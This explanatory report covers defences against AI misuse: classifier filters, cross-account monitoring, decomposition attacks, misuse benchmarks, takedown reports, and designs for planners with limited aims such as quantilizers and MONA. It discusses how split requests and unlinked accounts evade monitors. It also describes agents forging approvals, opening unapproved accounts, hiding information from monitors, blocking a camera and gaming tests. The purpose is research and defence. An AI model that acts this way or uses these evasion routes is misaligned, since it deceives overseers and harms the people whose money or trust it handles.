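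The size of the cut suggests that most of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish detection rates from before and after the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether the change weakened protection.

A filter can also seem more accurate because its rules have changed. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that the newest cybersecurity filters, for the next version of the model, produce 60% fewer false positives. This is partly because Anthropic now permits users to search for software flaws, though not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 adds that the company kept a wide safety margin because the new model is better at hacking.

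### Why plans are harder to filter than recipes

A recipe for a weapon contains distinctive details, such as named equipment and temperatures. Sharma and colleagues judged whether a jailbreak had worked by checking the answer for details like these, and a classifier can learn to recognise them too. A plan to rob the pension fund has few distinctive details, because it can use the same words as the fund's ordinary correspondence.

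The same plan can also serve a thief, a defender or a novelist. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a realistic account of how a fraudster could deceive a pension fund's trustees, and 900 are auditors and trainers, 80 are novelists and 20 are thieves. If their requests read alike, a filter can either block them all, turning away 980 honest people, or allow them all, helping 20 thieves. Better training would not help, because the text doesn't contain the information that separates the groups. Nor does reading the answer together with the question help when both look legitimate.

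Biology has the same problem to some extent. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. A developer can respond by blocking most of advanced biology, which inconveniences fairly few people, but blocking most planning would make the product useless.

Fable 5's results on cyberattacks show that blocking a whole subject can be effective. One outside tester found that it complied with none of the tester's single requests for help with planning an attack, developing an exploit or evading defences, even when combined with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The filter blocked most offensive security work regardless of purpose. This meant it did not have to recognise malicious plans, but it also frustrated defenders.

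The filters appear to add little outside the subjects they cover. Anthropic tested its models on harmful requests from 16 areas of its usage policy. Fable 5, with its filters on, responded harmlessly to 96.9% of them, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model without those filters, to 97.1%, a difference within the margin of error. On these tests, nearly all the protection came from the model's own training. That training would probably also be the main protection against a request for a fraud plan.

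Stopping an answer midway also protects less against a plan than against a laboratory procedure, because a plan's opening outline may already be its most useful part. Sharma and colleagues argue that partial protection is valuable against processes with many steps. In a simplified version of their argument, an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten essential steps has only a 0.6% chance of getting all ten. A fraud plan can work with more gaps, because the fraudster can fill many of them with common sense.

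Passing the request to a weaker model has a similar limit. It works in biology because Opus 4.8 has less knowledge than Fable 5 of the dangerous parts of the subject. But a weaker model's plan could be good enough to defraud a poorly run pension fund. The fallback would withhold only the extra help a stronger model could give, such as predicting how a careful bank would respond.

Filters can detect some harmful plans by how their parts fit together. The company 10a Labs tested filters like Fable 5's on the creation of ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It found that the filters responded both to risky words and, once enough pieces had appeared, to the overall pattern of the operation. The filters' training data emphasised long tasks of this kind. Another tester, ALICE, found that the filters blocked borderline requests inconsistently.

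A fraud filter could look for similar combinations, such as a named victim, a message in someone else's name and advice on avoiding a confirmation call. Each is common in legitimate work, but the combination is much more suspicious. The filter would probably catch careless thieves, and it might catch the fund's own agent if the agent wrote down its reasons for forging an approval. If the agent wrote only the approval, the text would look like a normal business message, and only the trustee whose name was on it could say it was false.

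A careful thief could leave out the victim's name, or ask for each part in a separate conversation, which would hide the combination from a filter that checks one conversation at a time.

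## Detecting plans that are requested in separate pieces

A thief planning the pension theft could ask one week how funds usually approve large payments, the next week for a letter introducing a new supplier, and later how long banks take to process a transfer. Auditors, suppliers and accountants make the same requests every day, and the answers become harmful only when someone combines them, so even a perfectly accurate filter would allow every request if it checked each one separately.

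Together, the requests can be strong evidence. Suppose there is one thief for every 100,000 honest users, and each of four requests is 30 times as common among thieves. After one such request, the odds that the user is a thief are 30 to 100,000, a probability of about 0.03%. If the four requests were independent, all four would make the odds 810,000 to 100,000, a probability of 89%. In practice the evidence would be weaker, because an auditor who asks about approvals will often ask about transfers too. And a monitor can combine the evidence only if it can link the requests to the same person.

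Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, set out this problem formally. Someone using a jailbreak wants a particular prohibited answer and either gets it or doesn't. What they call an inferential adversary wants to learn something prohibited, and can do so from answers that are all permitted. They measure the leak by how confident the adversary is in the correct answer to a prohibited question, before (p) and after (q) the exchange:

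leakage = q × log(q / p).

With natural logarithms, a rise in confidence from 10% to 90% scores 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% scores 0.02, although both are ninefold increases.

Glukhov and colleagues tested whether combining permitted answers could reveal harmful information, using weapons-related questions that a safety filter had flagged as unsafe. In biology, this method leaked about twice as much as a standard jailbreak (0.95 against 0.43 with one attacking model, and 0.59 against 0.28 with another) and set off the filter less often. The advantage in chemistry was smaller, and with one of the models it could have been due to chance. They also proved that any defence that guarantees a limit on such leakage must make the model less useful to honest users. The test questions were multiple-choice, so the experiment measured leaks of single facts. A plan is probably harder to protect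 because its pieces are more ordinary.

### From one conversation to many accounts

The narrowest form of stateful monitoring, which judges requests together, covers a single conversation. The monitor keeps the transcript or a running summary, updates its score after each message, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. If the summary records that a user has asked about one fund's approval procedure, its suppliers and its bank, a question about transfer times looks more suspicious than it would alone. But the monitor loses this information when the user starts a new conversation.

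An account history lasts longer than a single conversation and can hold past requests or summaries of them, earlier refusals, and metadata such as when the user was active. Several mildly suspicious conversations can trigger an alarm even if none would do so alone. A stricter design records which parts of a known dangerous task the account has received and blocks the request for the last part. This requires someone to break the task down in advance, which is difficult for fraud because there are many ways to gain a person's trust.

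The widest version looks for related activity across accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this to detect computer attacks. An ordinary monitor first scores each request from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness. Software then turns the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares this embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of requests, and if none is close enough, the request starts a new cluster. The system stores the most suspicious earlier requests in each cluster, whichever accounts they came from.

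The system raises an alarm when the highest few scores in a cluster total more than a threshold. Suppose it adds the top four and the threshold is 2. Four requests that each score 0.55 would total 2.2 and trigger an alarm, although a filter that blocks single requests at 0.9 would allow all of them. After an alarm, a second language model reads the new request alongside the stored ones and decides whether to allow it. About 99% of requests had almost no added delay.

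After these automatic decisions, a human reviewer usually reads the related conversations side by side, considers whether there is an innocent explanation, and looks for other accounts that belong to the same operation. The result may be a dismissal, a restriction or a ban. Through automated safeguards and staff investigations, Anthropic found 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It then used patterns in those accounts to update its classifiers and probes.

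Brown and colleagues hid simulated attacks among harmless conversations, mostly with coding agents. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly blocking 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. At a more sensitive setting, the new monitor caught 85% with 4.3% false positives, while the ordinary one had 9% false positives when it caught as many. The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. Six testers who fully knew how it worked then spent two months trying to defeat it. To the researchers' surprise, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variants of the same jailbreak across accounts.

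These gains are modest. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would interrupt 147,000 of every 10 million harmless conversations. Harmful conversations probably make up far less than 1% of real traffic, and the monitor's advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew. Brown and colleagues say that their method does not solve the problem.

### Comparing monitors

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) compares 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In some transcripts, a user splits a harmful goal into smaller requests, typically seven. Others contain prompt injections, which are harmful instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as an email. The benchmark also includes harmless conversations and conversations in which the agent refuses.

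Earlier tests mostly measured whether a monitor ever raised an alarm, but Pramod and colleagues also measured when it did. They marked a "harm window" in each harmful transcript, from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carried out the overall goal. When a user had split the request, this window was typically 10 messages long. They counted a monitor as on time only if its first alarm fell inside the window.

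The table shows results for four monitors that used the same underlying model. AUC is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The last two columns show results when a monitor may raise false alarms on up to 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC, prompt injection | AUC, split requests | Split requests caught | First alarm in the harm window |
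|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message, for harmful action | 0.92 | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for harmful intent | 0.52 | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, for harmful action by the agent | 0.99 | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that another step extracts from the conversation | 0.99 | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Reading the whole conversation helped monitors catch split requests, but judging a request's intent was almost useless against prompt injection, where the user is innocent. Judging the agent's actions worked against both split requests and prompt injection. Even the best monitor raised its first alarm at the right time in only half of the split-request cases.

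Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early, often on preparatory steps that were harmless in themselves. For a developer trying to stop a fraud, an early alarm is better than a late one. But it is based on less evidence, and a reviewer who sees only the preparation may be unable to tell whether the user is planning a fraud or an audit.

In one set of transcripts, the agent refused at the first harmful step, but monitors that judged its actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives. That makes sense for a monitor that decides whether to stop an agent, but for someone reviewing an account, a refused request for something harmful is still useful evidence about the user.

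Two features of the benchmark make the monitors look better than they would against a careful thief. First, many of the plans must have contained a step that looked harmful on its own, because the monitor that read only the latest message still caught 78% of the split requests. Second, the benchmark lets monitors flag one in ten harmless conversations, which is more than reviewers at a large service could hope to read. One language model also wrote all the agents' replies and simulated their tools, and none of the simulated users tried to evade a particular monitor.

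### When harmful and harmless use look identical

Suppose one account asks about payment approvals, another about supplier letters and a third about bank transfers. The accounts may belong to three unrelated people, or to one thief who will combine the answers. If the requests, their timing and everything else the service can observe are the same in both cases, no monitor can distinguish them, even though only the second leads to a theft.

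Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, turned this observation into a proof about what any such defence can achieve. They assume that a harmful task can be split into individually permissible requests that honest users also make. They also assume that the attacker can use accounts the service cannot connect and combine the answers where the service cannot observe, and that the service must allow or block each request before it releases the answer.

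The assumptions otherwise favor the defender, which can use the complete history of requests, unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of which piece of a dangerous task each request would supply. Reading the model's answers or internal activity doesn't reveal who will combine the pieces, because the model computes both from requests the defender already has.

To stop a task, the defender has to block at least one piece the attacker needs. If it cannot tell the attacker's request from honest requests for the same piece, it has to block those too, so the cheapest choice is the piece that the fewest honest users want. Let D be the number of honest requests for each task's least-wanted piece, added up over all tasks, and B the number of honest requests the defender is willing to block. If the attacker gets one attempt at each piece, the lowest success rate the defender can hold the attacker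 to is

1 − B/D, or zero if B is at least D.

Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks that commercial models refused when asked directly, but that could be split into pieces a model would supply separately. They also assembled 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. Stopping every attack would mean blocking 1,998 of these harmless requests (17.5%), or about 22 per task. A defender willing to block 1% of them, or about 114, would lower the attacker's success rate only to about 94%.

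The limit is less severe if honest users keep returning under accounts the service recognises while attackers arrive under new ones, because the defender can then trust the recognised accounts and block the new ones. In the most favourable arrangement, this stopped every attack while blocking about 0.8% of the matched requests. But the advantage disappears when attackers can try again. With the cap at 1%, the attacker's best achievable success rate rose to 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. The attacker learns from each decision what gets through, but the defender can't tell from a block whether it stopped an attacker or an honest user.

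The researchers then tested ten policies, including no defence at all and one given privileged information about which piece each request supplied. They capped blocking at 1% of the matched harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. In the main test, the best policy within these caps let 97.6% of attacks succeed. The privileged policy could stop every attack, but only by blocking 22% of the matched requests. On types of task new to the defences, every policy within the caps let at least 99% of attacks succeed at the first attempt and all of them by the second.

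One of the ten was an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' monitor, and it blocked almost nothing within the caps. The two studies are compatible because they used different harmless traffic. Brown and colleagues hid attacks among ordinary coding work, where a cluster of similar suspicious requests stood out, while Sun and colleagues hid them among harmless requests for exactly the same things. The caps were also tighter than the false-positive rates that Brown and colleagues accepted.

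How often the more pessimistic result applies depends on how much honest and malicious requests overlap in real traffic, and no public data measure this. The overlap is probably large for the pension scheme, since offices everywhere need most of the same help. The tested tasks were also synthetic.

### What would change the result

In Sun and colleagues' tests, a monitor that could identify who would combine the answers would stop every attack without blocking any honest requests. Monitoring therefore needs new information about users, or some control over what they can do with the answers. Sun and colleagues suggest several ways to provide these.

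If the service could reliably tell which requests came from the same person, it could treat the thief's four questions as one history. To do this, it could require identity checks for access, use payment records, or accept credentials that prove a person has only one account without revealing their name.

Charging a high fee for new accounts would limit how many identities a person could use and how many attempts they could make. A $100 fee would deter someone sending mass scams for small sums, but it would hardly matter to a thief who expected to take millions from a pension fund. It could also keep out honest people with little money.

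Controlling how people use the answers would work best when the model acts through tools. A developer could let an agent run code only inside a restricted environment, where nobody could combine the pieces into a working attack. Written advice is harder to control because a thief can copy it into a notebook. The remaining safeguard is then the bank, which can confirm a large payment with the trustees before releasing it.

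The fund's own misaligned agent is an easier case, because the fund runs it and can log all its actions in one place. Even then, a longer record may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent spread a hidden task over many separate code changes. A monitor that kept track of growing suspicion caught it, but those that only received more history did not. The fund's record would also be incomplete if the agent opened outside accounts, as Mythos 5 did during its attack on the software project.

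### What investigators have caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations, including espionage, extortion, fraud and political influence, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case, investigators connected about 70 supposedly independent news websites to a single operator's account, partly because the sites shared hosting. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, with little sign of a real audience. Many of its requests asked Claude to rewrite an existing story, and each would have looked like ordinary newsroom work on its own.

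Anthropic can sometimes find an influence campaign while its organisers are still building it, before a social media company could see any posts. But it can't follow the campaign once the material leaves Claude, and it may not see the planning either. In a Russian operation built around a radio station in the Central African Republic, the operators reused templates, which showed that they had done most of their planning before they opened Claude. Anthropic found that operation only after a tip from outside researchers.

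Account histories can also implicate the wrong person. One activist attacked European political parties and related organisations for a month and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist used only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the account histories mixed the activist's requests with the customers' normal ones. Banning such an account would punish the victim of the theft.

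OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two influence campaigns. In the first, Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to write forged leaks. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials. The second campaign, which was Iranian, used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI banned the accounts behind both campaigns.

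*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that Russian operators used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which revealed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. A progress report brings together the pieces that a monitor would otherwise have to connect. Investigations can also start from a small lead, as in an earlier Russian case where OpenAI began with some AI-generated social media posts and uncovered a much larger operation.

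These bans came late, since the earliest Iranian article that OpenAI identified appeared in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026, the month of the report. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI rated the two campaigns 4 and 5 on a six-point severity scale, and that they were the first it had reported as high-impact. A ban can end an operation's use of the model and help investigators recognise the next operation, but it can't withdraw a forged document that people have already shared, and it wouldn't return a pension fund's money.

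### Privacy and the cases nobody finds

A service can detect a plan assembled over six months only if it keeps six months of records. That means storing the private questions of millions of people, most of whom have done nothing wrong, and others could steal or demand those records. Brown and colleagues' clusters reduce the amount of data by storing only the more suspicious requests. But a service that uses them judges people partly by what strangers have asked. A biologist could lose access because several people who asked similar questions had worse intentions.

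Companies also decide for themselves what counts as suspicious. In *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026), Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says that AI companies have to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Monitoring across accounts heightens this concern, because software that connects the parts of a fraud could also connect the organisers of a banned protest. Limits on how long companies keep data, independent audits and a way to appeal against an account ban would reduce these risks, but none would remove them.

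The benefit is hard to weigh against these drawbacks because the companies' reports cover only what investigators found. Anthropic says its published cases are notable examples rather than typical misuse. Its 832 bans could account for most of the cyber misuse on its service or a tiny part of it, and a rise in bans could mean better detection or more crime. The operators in the reports often reused accounts, templates or infrastructure, which is partly why investigators found them. Operators who kept their requests separate are less likely to appear in the reports.

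Developers could better estimate how many operations their monitors miss by running simulated ones on their own services and counting how many are caught. They could also compare independent sources of detection. Suppose automated monitors find 80 operations and outside tips identify 20, with 10 on both lists. The monitors caught half of the operations known from tips. If they also caught half of all operations, the total is about 160, and 70 are on neither list. The most careful operators probably avoid both kinds of detection, so the true total would be higher.

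## Designing planners with limited aims

The pension fund's agent planned a forgery because its training rewarded high reported returns and it had the power to move money. Filters and monitors might catch that plan after the agent forms it. The fund could instead use a planner that has little reason to form such a plan, or no way to carry it out. Researchers have proposed limiting what a system can do with its plans, how hard it searches for them, how it learns which steps work, or whether it has goals at all. Most have been studied mainly through theory or small experiments, so there is less evidence for them than for filters or refusal training.

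### Separating plans from actions

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In one part, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he argued that the institute had neglected the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which plans routes far better than a person can but does not pursue a goal. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it.

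Stuart Armstrong's *Tools versus agents* quotes Karnofsky's definitions of the two kinds of system. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains the calculation to a person, including the likely intermediate results and other actions that score well. Suppose someone asks for a way to prevent human suffering, and the system finds two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, but a person reading a tool's list would choose the second. If the pension fund used a tool, the trustees would see the forged approval on a list and could reject it.

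An oracle is a confined system that only answers questions. The idea overlaps with that of tool AI, and *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* treats Karnofsky's tool as a kind of planning oracle. But an oracle may have its own goals, which is why its designers confine it.

Armstrong argues in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that a safe oracle should be much easier to specify than a safe agent. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an agent to act on different values, but they could all agree that an oracle should stay confined and answer accurately. A confined oracle can still influence people through its answers. Armstrong cites five role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Yudkowsky succeeded three times, although the gatekeepers stood to gain $10 by refusing.

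Armstrong therefore proposes further restrictions. An oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" has little room to manipulate anyone, though it also can't write a plan. Resetting it after each question makes some long-term schemes impossible. People can also check a random sample of its answers, chosen after it has given them. If 1,000 sampled answers are all correct, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of its answers are wrong. But this check would probably miss a single well-chosen lie. If an oracle gave one false answer in a million, a sample of 1,000 would have only a 0.1% chance of including it.

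The separation between planning and acting is also easy to undo. A language model that only writes text becomes an agent when a developer connects it to software that carries out what it writes. Developers have a strong incentive to do this because, as Armstrong acknowledges, an agent is much more useful for complex work involving research and experiments.

### Plans selected for human acceptance

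Even if a tool never acts, Armstrong argues, its plans may be dangerous because of how it chooses them. The argument has five premises:

1. The tool ranks plans by how likely they are to achieve the goal.
2. People carry out the plans and can stop partway.
3. A plan usually fails if people stop, so its rank depends partly on whether they will continue.
4. People may continue with a harmful plan because they misunderstand it, have come to depend on it, or can no longer stop it.
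5. The search is thorough enough to find such plans, and nothing in the ranking counts against them.

If all five are true, the search favours plans that people will not want to stop, or will not be able to. Suppose an honest investment plan would succeed 90% of the time if the trustees followed it, but there is a 40% chance that they would abandon it. Its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. A second plan, which hides its risks, would succeed only 80% of the time if followed, but the trustees have just a 5% chance of abandoning it, so its overall chance is 76%. A tool that ranks plans by predicted success puts the misleading plan first, even if the tool has no aim of deceiving anyone.

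Armstrong notes that a tool would have no reason to propose a plan with openly murderous steps, because people would refuse to continue. But this rules out only the plans that people recognise as harmful. A realistic plan may consist of steps such as funding a particular laboratory or emailing a particular politician, and people would depend on the tool's summary to know where those steps lead. If the tool scores a summary by whether people will later agree that it was good, a plan that changes their judgement can score well. Plans that bring people back to the tool for more advice may also score highly, since the tool's help makes most plans more likely to work.

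One reply is to rank plans on the assumption that people will follow each one to the end. The honest plan then wins by 90% to 80%, and misleading the trustees gains nothing. This removes the most direct pressure to mislead, but Armstrong points out that it requires sound predictions about things that will not happen. When a tool can predict that people would reject a plan, its prediction of what would follow if they accepted it may be nonsense. The tool also can't ignore all human reactions, because planning an investment requires predicting how banks and markets will respond. A plan might still mislead the bank even if it gained nothing by misleading the trustees.

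Another reply is that the search may be too weak to find such plans. Google Maps compares routes by travel time and contains no model of how to make a driver obey. Language models don't compare every possible plan either, but developers often train them on people's ratings, which can reward a plan for looking good as well as for being good. Armstrong's argument is therefore best read as a warning about what strong selection for success or approval can produce. It doesn't show that every tool will mislead its users. Armstrong concludes that a tool is somewhat safer than an agent, "but not by much". The difference is larger if people can judge the plans they receive, but judging them gets harder as planners improve.

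### Power as a step in most effective plans

A second argument also applies to systems that never act. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue based on a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, describes a hypothetical list of every possible plan to cure cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Money, influence and computing power help with almost any difficult project, so most plans near the top would involve acquiring them. There are many ways to acquire them, and most ignore other people's interests, because a plan that respects everything people value must satisfy many more conditions. An oracle that searched only for plans likely to work would therefore tend to return one that gains power at others' expense, even if the oracle had no goals and answered honestly.

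A planner's incentive to gain extra control should grow with the ambition of its goal. A request to cut a pension fund's trading costs by 1% can be met in many ways that involve no new powers. But if the planner is asked to guarantee that the fund can pay every pension for the next 100 years, almost any extra control would improve the odds, including control over the regulator or over future trustees who might change course.

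A commenter on the dialogue replaces "cure cancer" with other tasks, such as beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company or taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same form each time, but it clearly fails for chess, since chess programs win by searching for good moves, not by seizing resources. Its defenders therefore have to explain how difficult a task must be before the argument applies. The commenter guesses that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis. Neither case is strong evidence about curing cancer, because a chess game or a proof doesn't depend on the cooperation of hospitals, companies or governments.

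Others in the discussion answer that chess is safe because the program can choose only legal moves, whereas a planner free to do anything to win might distract or blackmail the grandmaster. They suggest that the danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it is tied to the outside world. That is plausible, but they don't specify how hard or how closely tied a task must be to become dangerous. The argument also concerns unlimited optimisers, while developers need to know whether the first system that can do a useful task will have to seek power.

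Counting plans also doesn't predict which plan a system will produce. Language models learn from human writing, in which most people who want to cure cancer apply for grants and run trials. Training or search that selects only for success can move a model away from such ordinary plans. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project was a small-scale example. One remedy is to narrow the task. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests restricting a system to one field of knowledge, limiting the actions it can take, and keeping its planning horizon short. Another is to limit how far the system's plans can depart from ordinary ones.

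### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a planner of this kind called a quantilizer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1%.

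Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution can raise the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1/q, so

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

If c(a) is the harm that action a does, and is never negative, adding up over all actions gives

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted distribution.

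Suppose a trusted fund manager's plans have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's risk is at most 100 times as high, or 1 in 10,000. It is that high only if every disastrous plan is among the top 1%. For example, out of a million equally likely plans, the one with the highest expected profit might be a fraud. An ordinary optimiser would choose it every time. The quantilizer would pick at random from the best 10,000 plans, so it would choose the fraud once in 10,000 uses on average.

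The guarantee doesn't require anyone to recognise the fraud. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random choice is very likely safe even if nobody can tell which apple is rotten. But this safety limits performance. A 0.01-quantilizer does about as well as the best of 100 plans from the trusted source, so it will rarely find an idea that the source would almost never produce. Making q smaller improves the plans but weakens the guarantee. With q at one in a million, the limit on the risk in this example reaches 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

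The guarantee is also useful only if harmful plans are rare in the trusted distribution. If 1 in 1,000 of fund managers' plans involves embezzlement, and embezzlement scores well on reported profit, a 0.01-quantilizer could embezzle up to 10% of the time. Random choice alone provides no protection, so the distribution itself has to make seizing power rare. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends formal results about power-seeking to quantilizers whose starting distribution treats all options as equally likely.

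Quantilizing also gives weaker protection when a system makes repeated choices. If the system quantilizes separately at each of three steps with q = 0.01, the probability of a particular harmful sequence can rise by a factor of 100³, or one million. A plan that the fund manager had a one-in-a-million chance of choosing could then become a certainty. Applying the method once to the whole plan avoids this, but if circumstances change and the system applies it again to adapt, the limit loosens.

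Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, identifies a subtler condition for the quantilizer's guarantee. A plan can have good or bad effects that its score leaves out, and the guarantee holds only if there is a limit to how good these effects can be. Without that limit, trusted people's plans might look acceptable on average only because large unscored benefits in some offset large unscored harms in others. The quantilizer could then select mainly the harmful plans.

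Carey tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games, each with a misleading score to maximise. Quantilizers did better on the real objective than ordinary optimisers in all three. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation of human players in a hopping-robot task. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied.

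Nobody has the true distribution of a trusted person's actions, so a system has to learn an approximation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies a related method, which penalises a system for straying from a trusted policy, and finds that the penalty can fail when the policy is a learned imitation. The imitation gives some probability to actions the person would never take, because it has too little evidence to rule them out. The paper proposes a "pessimistic" imitation that gives such actions very little probability and asks a person for help when it is unsure. In an extreme case, this imitation might rule out every action, and it could need human help indefinitely. In a 2026 exchange in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant still described how to train a quantilizer as an open problem.

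### MONA

Reinforcement learning normally trains a system to maximize the total of its present and future rewards. Early steps therefore get credit for the later rewards they make possible, even if no person understands the connection. In the pension fund, opening an unapproved account brings no reward at first, but it later lets the agent report higher returns. After enough training, the agent may learn to open the account for that reason.

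Google DeepMind researchers designed a method to remove this incentive. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, reward each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The two training objectives for a step are

ordinary training: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA: immediate reward + approval,

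where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for this step and later ones, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The overseer gives approval by predicting the step's value, without seeing what actually happens next.

Suppose an honest strategy earns the agent 2 points at each of three steps, while the forgery earns 0, 0 and then 10. If later rewards count fully, ordinary training favors the forgery because it totals 10 points against 6. Under MONA, the forgery's first step, opening the account, earns 0 points immediately, and the trustees have no reason to approve of an account whose purpose they can't see. If they give the honest first step 1 point of approval on top of its 2 points of reward, it scores 3 against 0, so training favors it even if the trustees don't detect the fraud. The agent can still learn long plans if each step makes sense to the trustees overseeing it.

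Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three small settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so its score rose while its code stayed poor. With MONA, its score was lower, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

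The second setting was a loan decision in which the model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training avoided the penalties but hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English rather than Welsh. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, that model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA was unaffected and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

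In the third setting, a simple program on a grid had to push one box into a hole while monitored by a camera. Programs that planned further ahead learned to block the camera and push in a second box for extra reward. The MONA version pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the program had to optimise further ahead to do the task well. Even with very noisy approval, it still performed well without blocking the camera over a range of horizons.

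The method stopped working when approval depended on outcomes. In a variation of the loan task, the researchers let a fixed copy of the model complete each decision and used the result as the approval. The model in training soon learned to convey nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible in advance. But the model can still gain by making a bad step look good to the overseer, so some of the pressure Armstrong describes remains.

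Using MONA mainly means losing strategies that work for reasons people don't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Experts first thought the move was a blunder but later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably have withheld approval, so MONA would have made the move difficult or impossible to learn. A MONA system might still outperform people, because they can often recognise a good step that they would not have thought of. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose possible harms they considered limited. They recommended it for cases where even rare, well-hidden failures would be unacceptable. An agent in charge of pension savings is arguably such a case.

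MONA prevents only schemes that need several steps. If an unapproved account already existed and the agent could raise its reported returns by moving money there, it could still learn to do so from the immediate reward. A plan written out in full also counts as a single step if the overseer rates it as one answer. MONA would then not separate the plan's parts, and safety would depend on whether the overseer could judge the whole plan. MONA also does not remove harmful goals that a model picked up elsewhere in training.

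### Scientist AI

Oracles, quantilizers and MONA agents may all have goals, but the "Scientist AI" that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in February 2025 is meant to have none. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and the other would use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system could forecast a dishonest fund manager's actions without aiming to make the fraud succeed or fail.

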